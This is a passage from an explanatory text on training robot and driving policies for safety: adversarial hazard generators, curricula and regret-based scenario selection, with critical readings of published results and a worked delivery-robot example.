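The reward and the policy's training loss stay the same. The critic only affects what the robot practises, and ANYbotics discards it after training. Training uses no importance weights, so the policy optimises its average return under the new mix of terrain. There was also no measured distribution p to correct towards, because the original mix was itself a training schedule.

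In simulation, the researchers compared the method with the standard terrain schedule and with two adaptive curricula, learning progress and prioritised level replay. Learning progress favours conditions in which the policy's returns are rising, while prioritised level replay favours those in which returns differ most from the policy's predictions. A run failed if the robot's torso touched anything.

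| Terrain | Prioritised level replay | Learning progress | Predictive safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle difficulty | 7.71% | 6.19% | 4.81% |
| Hardest | 9.24% | 7.19% | 6.69% |

These failure rates are averages over six trained policies per method. The gain over learning progress was only 0.16 percentage points on the easiest mix and averaged 0.8 points across all six test conditions, three of which had extra sensor noise. Success rates often varied by more than 0.8 points between policies trained with the same method.

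The critic does seem to recognise danger. Among the tenth of states that it rated riskiest, a collision followed within two seconds 6.9 times as often as average. It is less clear that its predictions are the reason for the improvement. Ovinnikov and colleagues tried several variants, with these average success rates:

| What sets the priority | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Predicted cost, worst outcomes (the full method) | 93.05% |
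| Predicted cost, average outcome | 90.40% |
| Worst costs actually recorded, no prediction | 91.38% |

With six policies each, neither difference from the full method is statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and Ovinnikov and colleagues accept that their results vary too much to support a firm causal claim. Their published figures also imply an average of about 92.3% for learning progress, which beats both alternatives without using any safety signal. Setting the tail at 1%, 10% or 20% instead of 5% gave 92.25%, 91.80% and 91.28%, so none of those versions beats learning progress. The full method's advantage in simulation therefore depends on setting the tail at 5%, and some of it may be luck.

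The hardware results are much more striking. ANYmal D robots walked over a step 25 cm high. Each method had three trained policies, and each policy had 100 crossings.

| Per 100 crossings | Standard schedule | Learning progress | Predictive safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossings with a shank contact | 25.7 | 29.0 | 10.7 |
| Foot scuffs | 31.0 | 14.3 | 29.0 |

The new method had the fewest crossings with shank contacts in all three sets of policies, but its robots scuffed their feet twice as often as those trained with learning progress. The safety cost covers thighs and shanks but not feet, and Ovinnikov and colleagues think that the training moved some contact to the feet. The same gap could be serious for a robot among people. If the cost counts collisions involving the robot's body but not the tray it carries, training could move the collisions to the tray. Ovinnikov and colleagues suggest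 predicting each kind of failure separately instead of combining them into one number.

On a staircase, the robot hit its shanks in 33 of 50 trips up and down with the standard policy, and in none of 50 with the new one. Foot scuffs fell from 14 to 7. The drop from 33 to 0 is far too large to be chance for these two policies. But if the trips were independent, the new policy's true contact rate could still be as high as about 6% by the 3/n rule, and all the trips used the same staircase. Everyone who wrote the paper works for ANYbotics, which makes the robots, so an independent test would be valuable.

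The robots climbed at nearly the same average speed after both kinds of training. They were commanded to walk at the same speed, so this was a weak test for over-caution. It does suggest that the new policy avoided contacts by placing its legs better, without slowing down. That makes the policy more skilful on stairs, but the result doesn't show whether the same training would teach a robot to slow down when someone might be hurt.

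## Training a policy against a hazard generator

Instead of setting the mix of hazards in advance, a builder can train a second learner to make the policy do badly. Training then becomes a game between the policy π and a hazard generator ν:

max_π min_ν J(π, ν),

where J is the policy's average return when it faces the hazards that ν produces. For any given policy, the generator looks for the hazards that lower the return most, and training looks for the policy that does best under them. Adaptive stress testing also uses a learned opponent, but it attacks a finished system, whereas here the policy learns in response.

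Because the nominal distribution p doesn't appear in this objective, a hazard that happens once a century outweighs a daily one if it lowers the return more. The engineer therefore has to keep hazards realistic by limiting what the generator can do.

### Pushing a simulated body off balance

Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, let the second learner, which they call the adversary, push on chosen points of a simulated robot's body. Whenever the policy receives a reward r, the adversary receives −r. Their algorithm, RARL, trains the two in turn:

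1. Give both learners random starting parameters.
2. Hold the adversary fixed, run the two together, and update the policy for several rounds to raise its return.
3. Hold the policy fixed, run them again, and update the adversary for several rounds to lower that return.
4. Go back to step 2 and repeat.

The adversary applies forces because nobody can list every way in which a simulator differs from reality, and many of the differences act like an extra force. High friction, for example, resembles a force opposing motion at the point of contact. The adversary has to keep learning because the policy could overfit to a fixed adversary.

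The adversary's maximum force plays a similar role to α in CVaR. With a limit of zero, RARL is ordinary reinforcement learning, and as the limit rises, the policy trains on worse outcomes. Pinto and colleagues warn that very large forces make learning unstable, and that an unreasonably strong adversary can always stop the robot from doing its task.

"Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning" tested its method, RARL, on five simulated robots, training 50 policies for each. Without disturbances, the best RARL policy beat the best ordinary one by 7% on a running cheetah and 8% on a two-legged walker, but scored about 1% less on a swimmer and a hopper. RARL's advantage was clearer when the robot's mass or the friction changed after training, which hurt the ordinary policies much more. The adversary's attacks also made sense. When a cart balancing a pole was already moving fast, the adversary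 pushed the pole in the direction of travel, so the cart had to go even faster to keep it upright.

All of these tests ran in simulation and measured return, so they are evidence of robustness rather than caution. A RARL adversary is trained to lower the robot's return, whether or not the result is dangerous. If blocking the corridor lowers the delivery robot's return more than a gentle collision does, the adversary will learn to block the corridor.

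### When the two learners chase each other

Alternating training can cycle through the same strategies. Suppose the delivery robot can keep to the left or right wall, and the generator can make a person step out from either side. As in the CVaR example, a fast run without a collision returns 10 points, a slow run 8 and a collision −100. If the generator currently sends people from the left, the robot's best response is to keep right at full speed. The generator then switches to the right, the robot moves left, and the generator switches back, so after four updates both are where they started.

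The robot never learns to slow down, because dodging always scores 10 points against the current attack and slowing scores 8. If people came from both sides equally often, dodging would average −45 and slowing would still score 8. Training against a generator that uses only one attack at a time can therefore teach a policy to dodge when more varied attacks would teach it to be cautious.

*Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (2020) replaces the single adversary with a group and picks one at random for each run. If the policy overfits to one adversary, another can exploit the weakness. In the corridor, one adversary on each side would be enough to make slowing down the better choice.

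According to *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026), theoretical work by Zhang, Hu and Başar showed that RARL can be unstable and have trouble converging even in linear-quadratic problems, where the state responds linearly to actions and the cost is quadratic. Control engineers can solve many such problems exactly, so RARL's trouble with them is a reason to doubt it on a real robot.

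A policy that withstands its training adversary may also fail against a better one. *Enforcing robust control guarantees within neural network policies* (2020) compared RARL with controllers mathematically guaranteed to be stable. Under worst-case disturbances within the permitted limits, the guaranteed controllers stayed stable, while RARL and the non-robust methods became unstable or had much larger losses. Such a guarantee requires known limits on the disturbances, which would be hard to specify for people in a corridor. RARL remains a standard baseline, and the benchmark library *RobustRLlib* (2026) includes two versions of it.

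RADIUM (Dawson and Fan, 2024) uses the same loop but replaces the single opponent with samples. It samples a set of likely failures and a set of policy repairs, favouring repairs that cope with those failures. When the simulator can calculate how a small change in each parameter would affect the outcome, RADIUM uses these gradients to guide the sampling. Because it favours likely failures, a very unlikely hazard should have less influence than in a pure min–max game. A repair must also handle the whole set, so moving to the other wall scores badly if the set includes people coming from both sides. Dawson and Fan also found that repaired policies were more robust on hardware.

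*Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (Shi et al., 2024) attacked learned walking controllers for four-legged robots with well-chosen sequences of small disturbances. The attacks caused controllers that had seemed robust to fail, both in simulation and on a real robot. Random pushes would seldom occur in such a damaging order. Retraining on the attacks made the controller more robust.

### Other road users as the adversary

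Generators for automated driving usually edit recorded traffic. Wang, Pun and colleagues (2021), in *AdvSim*, took a recorded scene, picked a vehicle near the tested car, and changed how that vehicle steered and accelerated over the next five seconds, within its physical limits. They also altered the tested car's laser scans to match, including the areas the moved vehicle now hid. The search could therefore expose failures to see a hazard as well as failures to plan around it.

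Across four driving systems, the edits raised the average collision rate from 13.9% to 32.8%. Wang and colleagues compared several search algorithms on one of the systems, P3. Bayesian optimisation caused collisions in 28.5% of scenes with 75 runs per scene, a genetic algorithm in 23.3% with 1,600 runs, and a simple random search in 14.7% with 100.

Each edited path must stay clear of the path the human driver originally took. The driver's path is therefore a known way to avoid a collision in every scene, and the system trains on it as the correct answer. But this rules out any scene in which the driver would have had to do something different. If the delivery robot's builder used this method, people could step out only where the demonstrator's recorded run would have missed them, and the robot would learn to carry on at the demonstrator's speed.

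Retraining P3 on generated scenes cut its collision rate from 32.0% to 17.7% under attack and from 8.5% to 7.3% in the original scenes. Training on difficult recorded scenes, without a generator, achieved much of this improvement, with rates of 21.1% under attack and 7.0% in the original scenes.

The attacks also depend heavily on their target. Scenes that AdvSim built against the other three systems made P3 collide in only 7% to 14% of cases. A retrained policy is in effect a new target, so engineers need to generate new attacks against it.

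Rempe, Philion and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior*, wanted traffic that was plausible as well as physically possible. They trained a neural network on recorded traffic to turn a short list of numbers for each vehicle into a realistic path. Their method, STRIVE, searches for numbers that lead to a collision with the tested car and penalises unlikely ones. It relaxes the penalty for the vehicle closest to hitting that car, because the recordings contain no collisions and a strict penalty would make collisions hard to produce.

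STRIVE then keeps the other vehicles on their attacking paths and searches for an escape, a path on which the tested car avoids the crash. It discards the scene if it can't find one. Starting from scenes that looked likely to produce a useful collision, it raised the crash rate of a rule-based planner from 1.2% to 27.4%, and it found an escape for 86.8% of the crashes. Crashes from behind were the least likely to have an escape, since the driver behind was often to blame.

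Rempe and colleagues then retuned the planner's settings on ordinary and generated scenes together. Its collision rate in new generated scenes fell from 68.6% to 51.4%, but it collided somewhat more often in ordinary scenes. The remaining crashes in generated scenes were faster, averaging 13.9 m/s instead of 10.5. Most head-on and rear crashes happened under every setting because the planner couldn't change lanes. A safe path existed, but engineers would have to add lane changing before more training could help the planner take it.

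### Retraining in the loop

STRIVE takes two to three minutes per scene, which is too slow for a generator that has to keep up with a changing policy. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *CAT*, cut this to 3.3 seconds and caused slightly more crashes. Their method, closed-loop adversarial training, takes a recorded scene and uses a traffic-prediction model to propose 32 paths that another vehicle might plausibly take. It then compares each path y with the policy's last five runs in that scene:

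score(y) = P(y) × Σⱼ P(run j) × P(collision | y, run j).

P(y) is how plausible the path is, and the sum estimates how likely it is to hit the tested car. The path with the highest score becomes the next training scenario. At the blind corner, with three candidate paths and equal weight on each recent run, the calculation might look like this:

| What the person does | Plausibility | Recent runs hit | Score |
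|---|---|---|---|
| Walks on past the corner | 0.6 | 0 of 5 | 0 |
| Cuts across in front | 0.3 | 2 of 5 | 0.12 |
| Sprints at the robot | 0.1 | 4 of 5 | 0.08 |

CAT would pick the person who cuts across. Once the robot has learned to avoid them, its recent runs no longer cross that path, so that hazard's score falls and CAT picks another.

Zhang and colleagues used 400 recorded scenes for training and 100 for testing. They compared CAT with training on unedited traffic, on attacks that followed hand-written rules, and on attacks generated once before training began. To test the finished policies under attack, they generated new attacks against each one.

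| Training traffic | Crashes, normal traffic | Crashes, under attack | Route completed, normal traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited recordings | 19.9% | 43.3% | 72.9% |
| Rule-based attacks | 15.6% | 30.3% | 62.4% |
| Attacks generated once | 17.2% | 37.0% | 68.9% |
| CAT | 13.4% | 28.2% | 72.5% |

The policy trained with CAT had the fewest crashes in both tests and completed almost as much of the route as the policy trained on unedited traffic. Training on attacks that were generated once and never updated gave a much smaller improvement. The only hazards tested were other vehicles, with one attacker per scene. The attacker follows a fixed path during the run, so it can't react to the policy the way a person in a corridor can.

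Training against the rule-based attacks reduced crashes, but the policy completed 10.5 percentage points less of the route in normal traffic. A policy that crashes less should, if anything, get further, so the badly chosen hazards seem to have made it over-cautious, which is also how Zhang and colleagues interpret the result.

### Hazards with no way out

If a generator is rewarded for collisions, nothing in its reward favors scenarios in which the policy can avoid them. Suppose the delivery robot can take a corner fast, take it slowly, or stay where it is for a return of zero. The other returns are the same as before.

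| Scenario | Fast | Slow | Stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody steps out | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| A person steps out with room to stop at low speed | −100 | 8 | 0 |
| A person steps out right against the robot | −100 | −100 | 0 |
| Somebody runs into the robot wherever it is | −100 | −100 | −100 |

In the last row, every action leads to the same outcome. A policy-gradient update makes an action more likely when it does better than average in that situation, and here no action does. The update is zero on average, so these runs use training time and add noise without making any action consistently more likely.

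Scenarios like the one in the third row are more harmful because they reward the robot for not moving. If they make up a share u of training and slowing works in all the rest, slowing returns 8 − 108u on average, so the robot does better by never setting off once u exceeds about 7.4%. These scenarios are solvable only if the robot doesn't have to deliver the drink.

Limiting the generator's strength helps only if the engineer knows where to set the limit. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022) points out that earlier methods of this kind assume somebody has already set the limit correctly. Its own method is meant to produce a robust policy even when the adversary can choose unrealistically hard conditions. Another remedy is to select scenarios by regret, because a failure that no policy could avoid has zero regret.

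### Attacks that leave an escape

*From Attacks to Curricula* (Mei, Nie and colleagues, 2026) makes solvability part of the generator's training. Its method, AlignADV, still looks for scenarios where the current policy gets a low return, but only among those where some policy could do acceptably well. It uses the same traffic-prediction model as CAT to propose 32 attacking paths per scene. A rule-based expert then drives against each path, and the path counts as solvable if the expert avoids a collision and completes at least 85% of its route.

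Mei and colleagues pair a solvable path w with an unsolvable path l from the same scene. They then adjust the generator with direct preference optimisation, which minimises

−log σ(β × [log(G(w)/G₀(w)) − log(G(l)/G₀(l))]).

Here G is the probability that the adjusted generator gives a path, G₀ is the probability before adjustment, β is a constant, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the generator makes the solvable path more likely, and the unsolvable one less likely, than before adjustment. If the expert fails on every path in a scene, the method favors the paths on which the expert gets further. Scenes in which every path is solvable are left out.

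The adjustment cut the number of unsolvable paths from 606 to 20, out of roughly 15,000, while the average minimum time to collision stayed at about 0.58 seconds. Before the adjustment, only about 4% of candidate paths were unsolvable, but the share was probably much higher among the paths CAT picked, because it picks the candidate most likely to cause a collision.

The second part of AlignADV predicts how the current policy will do in each scenario without running it. Mei and colleagues record the policy's actions in 149 standard situations, which they call its behavioural fingerprint. A neural network estimates the policy's probability of success, p̂, from this fingerprint, the actions the policy would take at 20 moments from an earlier run of the scenario, and estimates of how good those actions are. Training draws scenarios in proportion to 1 − p̂, and the method updates its predictions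 every 25,000 steps. By halfway through training, it makes the drawn scenario adversarial in 90% of runs.

The predictor is right 73% of the time. Among the 10% of cases where the predicted probability of failure is highest, the policy fails in 88.5%. Removing the fingerprint lowers accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points. This way of sampling also needs the solvability filter, because an unsolvable scenario has a success probability of zero and would otherwise receive the highest weight.

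Mei and colleagues trained on 382 recorded scenes and tested on 98 others:

| Training | Crashes, normal traffic | Crashes, under attack | Route completed, normal traffic | Steps to a crash rate below 16% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited recordings | 18.65% | 40.31% | 73.69% | Not reached |
| CAT | 15.95% | 35.77% | 75.73% | 950,002 |
| Solvable attacks, random sampling | 14.79% | 33.27% | 77.84% | 692,842 |
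| Full AlignADV | 11.80% | 31.37% | 79.30% | 564,274 |

The full method reached the target with 40.6% fewer steps than CAT and ended with a 26% lower crash rate in normal traffic. In attack scenarios, which contain the rare hazards, the crash rate was only 12% lower. Route completion rose as crashes fell, so the policy didn't become safer by stopping more often.

The saving in steps depends heavily on the 16% target. CAT only just met it, finishing at 15.95% when training ended at a million steps, and a target of 17% might have given quite a different saving. The step count also leaves out preparation, which includes training the predictor on the runs of many earlier policies.

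Most of the 4.2-point improvement in normal traffic came from the predictor. Making the attacks solvable accounts for only 1.2 points of it, less than the variation between training runs. Solvability accounts for 2.5 points of the 4.4-point improvement under attack, which is better evidence that it matters.

### The expert as judge

AlignADV's definition of solvable depends on what its expert driver can do. The expert follows its lane and responds to danger by braking, or by accelerating if the threat comes from behind and the road ahead is clear. It doesn't swerve, so a hazard that can only be avoided by swerving counts as unsolvable, and the generator learns to stop producing it. The expert must also complete 85% of its route in a scene that lasts nine seconds. A scene where the only safe response is to stop and wait may therefore also count as unsolvable, even though it could teach a robot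 caution.

The expert can also be too capable, because it knows exactly where every other vehicle will go. STRIVE's search for an escape has the same advantage. At the delivery robot's blind corner, an expert that knew a person was about to step out would brake in time, so the scenario would count as solvable. The robot can't see the person, and training it on too many hidden hazards like this could make it over-cautious, even though each one is solvable.

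Mei and colleagues suggest replacing the rule-based expert with a group of more advanced ones. That could recover the hazards that require a swerve, but the foresight problem would remain if the new experts could still see the future. An expert limited to the robot's own sensors would give a fairer test of what the robot could have avoided.

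## Curricula: deciding how hard the next hazard should be

A solvable hazard can still be too hard for the current policy to learn from. Suppose a person steps out 0.5 m ahead of the delivery robot, and the policy avoids them once in 1,000 tries. In about nine out of ten batches of 100 such runs, every run ends in a collision, so training has no success to learn from. If the person steps out 3 m ahead and the policy never hits them, training has no failures to compare with the successes. At 1.5 m, about half the runs in each batch fail, so training can pick out what the successful runs did differently. A reward that also counts near-misses reduces the problem, since some failures then score better than others.

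A curriculum is a rule for changing the training distribution q as the policy improves, usually from easy scenarios to hard ones. Lee warns against changing q so quickly that the policy stops getting useful signals, and advises checking that the final q still covers the conditions in which the robot will work.

### Promotion, wider ranges and learning progress

In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) trained thousands of simulated four-legged robots at once, using a rule borrowed from video games to set the difficulty of each robot's terrain. Each robot starts in the middle of a square of terrain with 8 m sides and is told how fast to walk. If it walks off the square, its next run is on harder terrain, such as stairs with higher steps. If it covers less than half the distance its speed requires, it goes back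 to easier terrain. For example, a robot told to walk at 0.3 m/s for 20 seconds should cover 6 m. It moves up a level if it walks 4 m straight to the edge and leaves the square, stays at the same level if it covers 3.5 m, and moves down if it covers 2.5 m.

Robots that complete the top level restart at a random level, so that the policy doesn't forget the easier terrain. After 1,000 policy updates, robots had reached the highest level on every type of terrain, including 20 cm steps. Full training took under 20 minutes on one graphics card. *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (2020) had already adapted terrain to the policy using a particle filter, which keeps a collection of terrain settings and resamples the useful ones. Rudin and colleagues' rule avoids that computation.

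Automatic domain randomisation, which OpenAI used to train a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's cube, widens parameter ranges instead. It starts with one value per parameter and tests the policy at the edges of the current ranges. Suppose floor friction varies between 0.5 and 0.7, and the engineer sets success thresholds of 80% for widening the range and 40% for narrowing it. If the robot succeeds in 85% of runs at a friction of 0.5, the range grows to 0.48–0.7. If it succeeds in 30%, the range shrinks to 0.52–0.7. Widening a range keeps the easy settings but may add some that no policy can handle. In *High-speed control and navigation for quadrupedal robots on complex and discrete terrain* (2025), a baseline curriculum for crossing stepping stones reached moderate difficulty, then stalled when infeasible settings became too common.

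For learning progress, which ANYbotics used as a baseline, a simple rule is to share out new runs in proportion to the change in success rate. With invented figures for the blind corner, it works like this:

| Distance at step-out | Earlier success | Current success | Change | Share of new runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 95% | 96% | 1 point | 6% |
| 1.5 m | 40% | 55% | 15 points | 94% |
| 0.5 m | 0% | 0% | 0 points | 0% |

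An impossible hazard gets no runs, so the engineer doesn't need to test separately whether it is solvable. The 0.5 m case may become learnable later, so it makes sense to spread a fixed share of runs over all conditions. Using the size of the change, whether up or down, also gives the policy more practice in conditions it is forgetting. The weakness is that the measured change is noisy. If each success rate comes from 100 runs and is near 50%, chance typically shifts the measured change by about 7 points.

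### Widening the range only while the robot can recover

Bai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *HORIZON*, widen the ranges for a simulated four-legged robot and undo any step that goes wrong. They sort the simulator's parameters into seven groups: motor behaviour, mass, disturbances such as pushes, contact, inertia, centre of mass, and starting state. The algorithm widens one group, trains the policy for a while, then makes two checks:

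1. Under the wider range, runs must last at least 85% of their full length, and the robot must follow its commanded velocity closely enough.
2. Under the last range it mastered, the policy's tracking error must be no more than 5% higher than the saved policy's, and its return no more than 5% lower.

If the policy passes both, the algorithm saves it along with the new range. If not, the algorithm reloads the saved policy and tries another group or a smaller step, 40% of the way from the mastered limit to the failed one. For example, if the robot can cope with twice its normal mass but fails at three times, the smaller step is to 2.4 times.

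The second check adds useful information. Bai and colleagues examined the three decisions that followed each of 1,509 training phases. The mastered range grew in 85.8% of cases where the policy had passed both checks, but in only 55.6% where it had passed the first and failed the second. A policy can also recover after a failure. In one run, the motor range failed after about 4,500 iterations, but the policy later mastered a much wider one.

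The hardest test shifts all seven groups at once, beyond realistic values. These are average success rates over five policies:

| Training | Success |
|---|---|
| HORIZON, widening four groups | 36.8% |
| HORIZON, widening all seven groups | 28.1% |
| Active domain randomisation | 14.7% |

Active domain randomisation, an earlier adaptive method, has the same abbreviation (ADR) as OpenAI's method. Bai and colleagues also tried training on the hard ranges from the start, and running HORIZON without the rollback. In both cases the robot's runs stayed short and training made little progress.

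They conclude that too much variety dilutes the useful runs, since four-group policies beat seven-group ones. This is less certain than it seems, because they had chosen the four groups using the same family of tests. On six other combinations that played no part in the choice, the four-group policies won three and lost three, with almost identical averages.

The rollback seems well worth using in hazard training too. If a round of training teaches the delivery robot to handle people stepping out from the right but makes it worse with people from the left, the builder should discard that round, however large the improvement.

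### Finding difficulty on terrain without levels

Stairs have an obvious order of difficulty, but a cluttered room doesn't. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Level Automatic Curriculum Learning for Legged Locomotion on Unstructured Terrain*, let a neural network learn what the current policy finds difficult. Their method, TACL, works in a loop:

1. The policy attempts random paths across a terrain map, each made up of short segments, and the algorithm records whether it completes each segment.
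2. One network compresses the shape of the ground along a segment, together with the previous segment and the angle of the turn between them, into a short code. A second network learns to predict the probability of failure, d, from that code.
3. A sampler shifts the points along a path until each segment's d is close to a target, usually a moderate one.
4. The policy trains on these paths, and the loop starts again.

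The sampler calculates a path's mismatch by adding up how far each segment's predicted failure rate is from the target. If the target is 0.5, a path with predicted failure rates of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 has a mismatch of 0.2. A path with rates of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 has a mismatch of 0.8, even though its average difficulty is the same. The target range never changes, but as the policy improves, it takes a higher platform to produce the same predicted failure rate, d.

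On a map with obstacles up to 0.6 m high, TACL's policy completed 94.6% of 1,000 random paths, compared with 35.2% for a policy trained on random paths. In a separate platform-climbing test, the rates were 94.5% and 39.6%. Liu and colleagues report an improvement of 56.3% in their abstract, but these differences are about 59 and 55 percentage points. The benefit is large by any of these figures, but it depends on a good difficulty estimate. Without the compression step, the predictor's accuracy fell from 92.5% to 67.3%, and the policy's success rate fell to about 47%.

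The comparison with a hand-made curriculum is less one-sided. At the end of training, TACL's success rate averaged 84.25% across four obstacle types at their highest difficulty, against 65.75% for the hand-made curriculum. But the hand-made curriculum had averaged 86.5% a tenth of the way through training before getting worse, so stopping it then would have given a slightly better result than TACL's final one. The hand-made curriculum always used the same paths, and its policy did badly on new ones. When robots approached platforms from many directions, TACL's policy succeeded in 98.4% of runs and the hand-made curriculum's in 58.7%.

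### Ability and harm

These experiments show that curricula can make robots much more capable, but they provide little evidence about whether curricula make robots more cautious. Like a search for failed tasks, a success threshold ignores how much harm a failure does, so it treats getting stuck behind a chair and knocking over a toddler as equally difficult if both happen equally often. A curriculum based on learning progress gives them equal practice if the robot is improving at both at the same rate. AlignADV's predictor also ignores harm when it estimates only the probability of success.

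Success thresholds are also too lax for serious hazards. Nine in ten step-outs at the blind corner already end without a collision, so a rule that promotes the policy at 80% success would do so before it had learned anything there. Rudin and colleagues' rule could also give a robot less practice with a hazard if it slows down for it. The rule returns a robot to easier terrain for slowing to less than half its commanded speed, but promotes one that knocks its shins on every step if it gets across, although the knocks reduce its reward.

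A better rule would base promotion on dangerous failures. For example, the builder could freeze the policy, test it on 300 step-outs, and promote it only if none ends in a collision. By the 3/n rule, passing this test would put the collision rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. Predictive Safety Curricula choose conditions by predicted harm, and *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (2026) generates and orders scenarios to improve a probabilistic safety guarantee.

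### Does a simulated learner need protection?

*Safety-Prioritizing Curricula for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Koprulu, Simão and colleagues, 2025) describes a curriculum that starts with tasks in which the policy breaks few safety rules. In one test, the policy must get from the bottom of a maze to goals at the top while avoiding a hazardous area in between. CURROT, a standard curriculum, gradually moves the training goals towards the top, straight through the hazardous area. Goals there are close to the start, so the policy can earn high returns by reaching them, but training on them encourages it to break the safety rule.

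Koprulu and colleagues' method, SCG, first favours goals that the policy can reach with few violations, then those with high returns. Finally, it moves towards the real goals while keeping both violations and returns within set limits. In the maze, the sequence of goals detours up a safe corridor.

In three simulated tasks, SCG's typical final policy had no violations and the highest success rate. CURROT's final policies had no violations either, but they succeeded less often in two of the tasks, and CURROT led to more violations during training in the maze. Other curricula, including one based on learning progress, did worse.

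Turchetta, Kolobov and Shah (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction*, argue for protecting the learner when mistakes during training can have serious consequences. Their automatic instructor steps in before the learner breaks a rule. The argument makes sense for a robot learning in a real corridor, but it doesn't apply in a simulator, where breaking a rule hurts nobody.

Protection could still matter if early violations lead the policy to learn unsafe behavior that persists. Koprulu and colleagues found weak evidence of this, from a small number of training runs, in a task where the robot pushes a box. When they skipped the safety-first phase, the typical policy was still safe, but several runs produced unsafe ones.

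Other researchers relax the safety limit instead of removing the hazard. *Curriculum Design for Trajectory-Constrained Agent* (Tzannetos, Kamalaruban and Singla, 2025) tightens the limits gradually during training. The delivery robot might at first be allowed to pass 0.3 m from people, and later have to stay 1.5 m away. *Relaxed Exploration Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Shperberg, Liu and Stone, 2023) reports that its curriculum produced policies with higher returns in deployment than training under the strict limits alone. A higher return doesn't necessarily mean less harm, but it is a reason not to require safe behaviour from the first simulated run. A builder can try both approaches and keep the policy with fewer dangerous failures on held-out scenarios.

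### Searching for the schedule itself

Every rule so far relies on a guess about what makes a scenario useful, such as moderate difficulty or rapid progress. In *Lamarck's Driving School*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead judge a training distribution by how well a simulated car drives after training on it. Ten distributions compete in each of 12 generations, with each distribution used to train a policy for 25,000 steps. The best distributions pass on their settings, sometimes mixed or randomly altered, to the next generation, along with their trained policies. The title refers to Lamarck's theory that offspring inherit what their parents acquired in life.

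Ye and colleagues then averaged the best distributions into a fixed schedule of six stages and used it to train new policies from scratch. The schedule doesn't run from easy to hard, since its fast, dense traffic comes between steps 75,000 and 150,000 of 300,000 and is followed by sparse traffic on more complex roads, then by slow or smooth traffic with large gaps.

They compared the schedule with unedited recordings, a hand-made curriculum in three stages from easy to difficult, and the adversarial training method CAT. The test scenes came from two collections of recorded traffic, Waymo and nuScenes. The figures are averages over five policies per method:

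| Training | Overall score (out of 100) | Collisions, Waymo | Collisions, nuScenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited recordings | 78.62 | 18.20% | 22.17% |
| Hand-made curriculum | 79.77 | 15.20% | 22.89% |
| CAT | 80.09 | 16.20% | 20.00% |
| Six-stage schedule | 82.71 | 13.20% | 21.93% |

The new schedule beats the hand-made one by 2.9 points overall, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Its advantage in collisions is much less certain, because the gap of two percentage points on Waymo is within the variation between training runs, and CAT had the fewest collisions on nuScenes.

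The comparison also leaves out the search, which took 3 million training steps, ten times as many as each policy in the table. Ye and colleagues point out that builders can reuse the schedule, which spreads those steps over several policies. But they ran the search only once, and a hand-made curriculum might also improve with 3 million steps of tuning.

The overall score gives success rates 60% of the weight, collision rates 25%, and how often the car leaves the road 15%. Fewer collisions directly account for only about 0.4 of the 2.9-point gain over the hand-made curriculum, although avoiding a crash can also turn a failed run into a successful one. To find a schedule for a cautious delivery robot, the builder would need to give collisions with people far more weight and penalize needless delay.

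## Choosing scenarios by regret

A middling success rate suggests that a scenario is worth practising, but it doesn't tell the builder how much better the robot could have done there. Regret does. The regret of a policy π in a scenario θ is

Regret(π, θ) = max_π′ J(π′, θ) − J(π, θ),

where J(π, θ) is the average return of π in θ, and the maximum is over all possible policies π′. If the delivery robot returns −100 at a corner where the best possible policy returns 8, its regret there is 108. Regret is zero when no policy could have done better.

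Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, proposed using regret to choose training scenarios automatically. The builder supplies a simulator with adjustable parameters but doesn't say how often each setting should appear. A second learner, the designer, picks the settings that maximise the policy's regret, while training changes the policy to reduce it:

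min_π max_θ Regret(π, θ).

RARL's adversary plays a similar game, except that it minimises the policy's return. The table below shows why this difference matters, using the returns of three fixed policies in three scenarios, with the regret in brackets. In the third scenario, somebody runs into the robot whatever it does, but the impact is lighter if the robot is moving more slowly.

| Scenario | Go fast | Go slowly | Stand still |
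|---|---|---|---|
| Open corridor | 10 (0) | 8 (2) | 0 (10) |
| Blind corner with a step-out | −100 (108) | 8 (0) | 0 (8) |
| Unavoidable impact | −100 (10) | −95 (5) | −90 (0) |
| Lowest return | −100 | −95 | −90 |
| Largest regret | 108 | 5 | 10 |

Standing still has the best worst-case return, −90, so a builder who maximizes worst-case return picks it. The robot then gives up every delivery to soften an impact that it can't prevent. A builder who minimizes maximum regret picks going slowly, because regret from the unavoidable impact includes only the few points that a better policy could have saved.

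Over-caution produces regret too. If the robot always stands still, its regret is largest in the open corridor, so the designer will show it open corridors. A generator that minimises return would show it only unavoidable impacts.

The comparison covers only these three fixed policies. A robot that stood still in a random 23% of runs and moved slowly in the rest would have a largest average regret of about 3.8. A robot that adjusted its speed to what it saw might do even better.

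### What minimax regret guarantees

Dennis and colleagues took the rule from decision theory, where Leonard Savage proposed it in 1951 for choices where the probabilities of the outcomes are unknown. The policy is guaranteed to have the lowest worst-case regret any policy can achieve at a Nash equilibrium, where neither the designer nor the policy can do better by changing only its own behaviour.

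Under certain conditions, this also means that the policy succeeds wherever success is possible. Suppose that every run counts as either a success or a failure, and let C be the lowest return for a success minus the highest return for a failure. Dennis and colleagues require the following:

- C is positive.
- The returns of any two successes differ by less than C.
- The returns of any two failures differ by less than C.
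- Some single policy succeeds in every scenario where success is possible.

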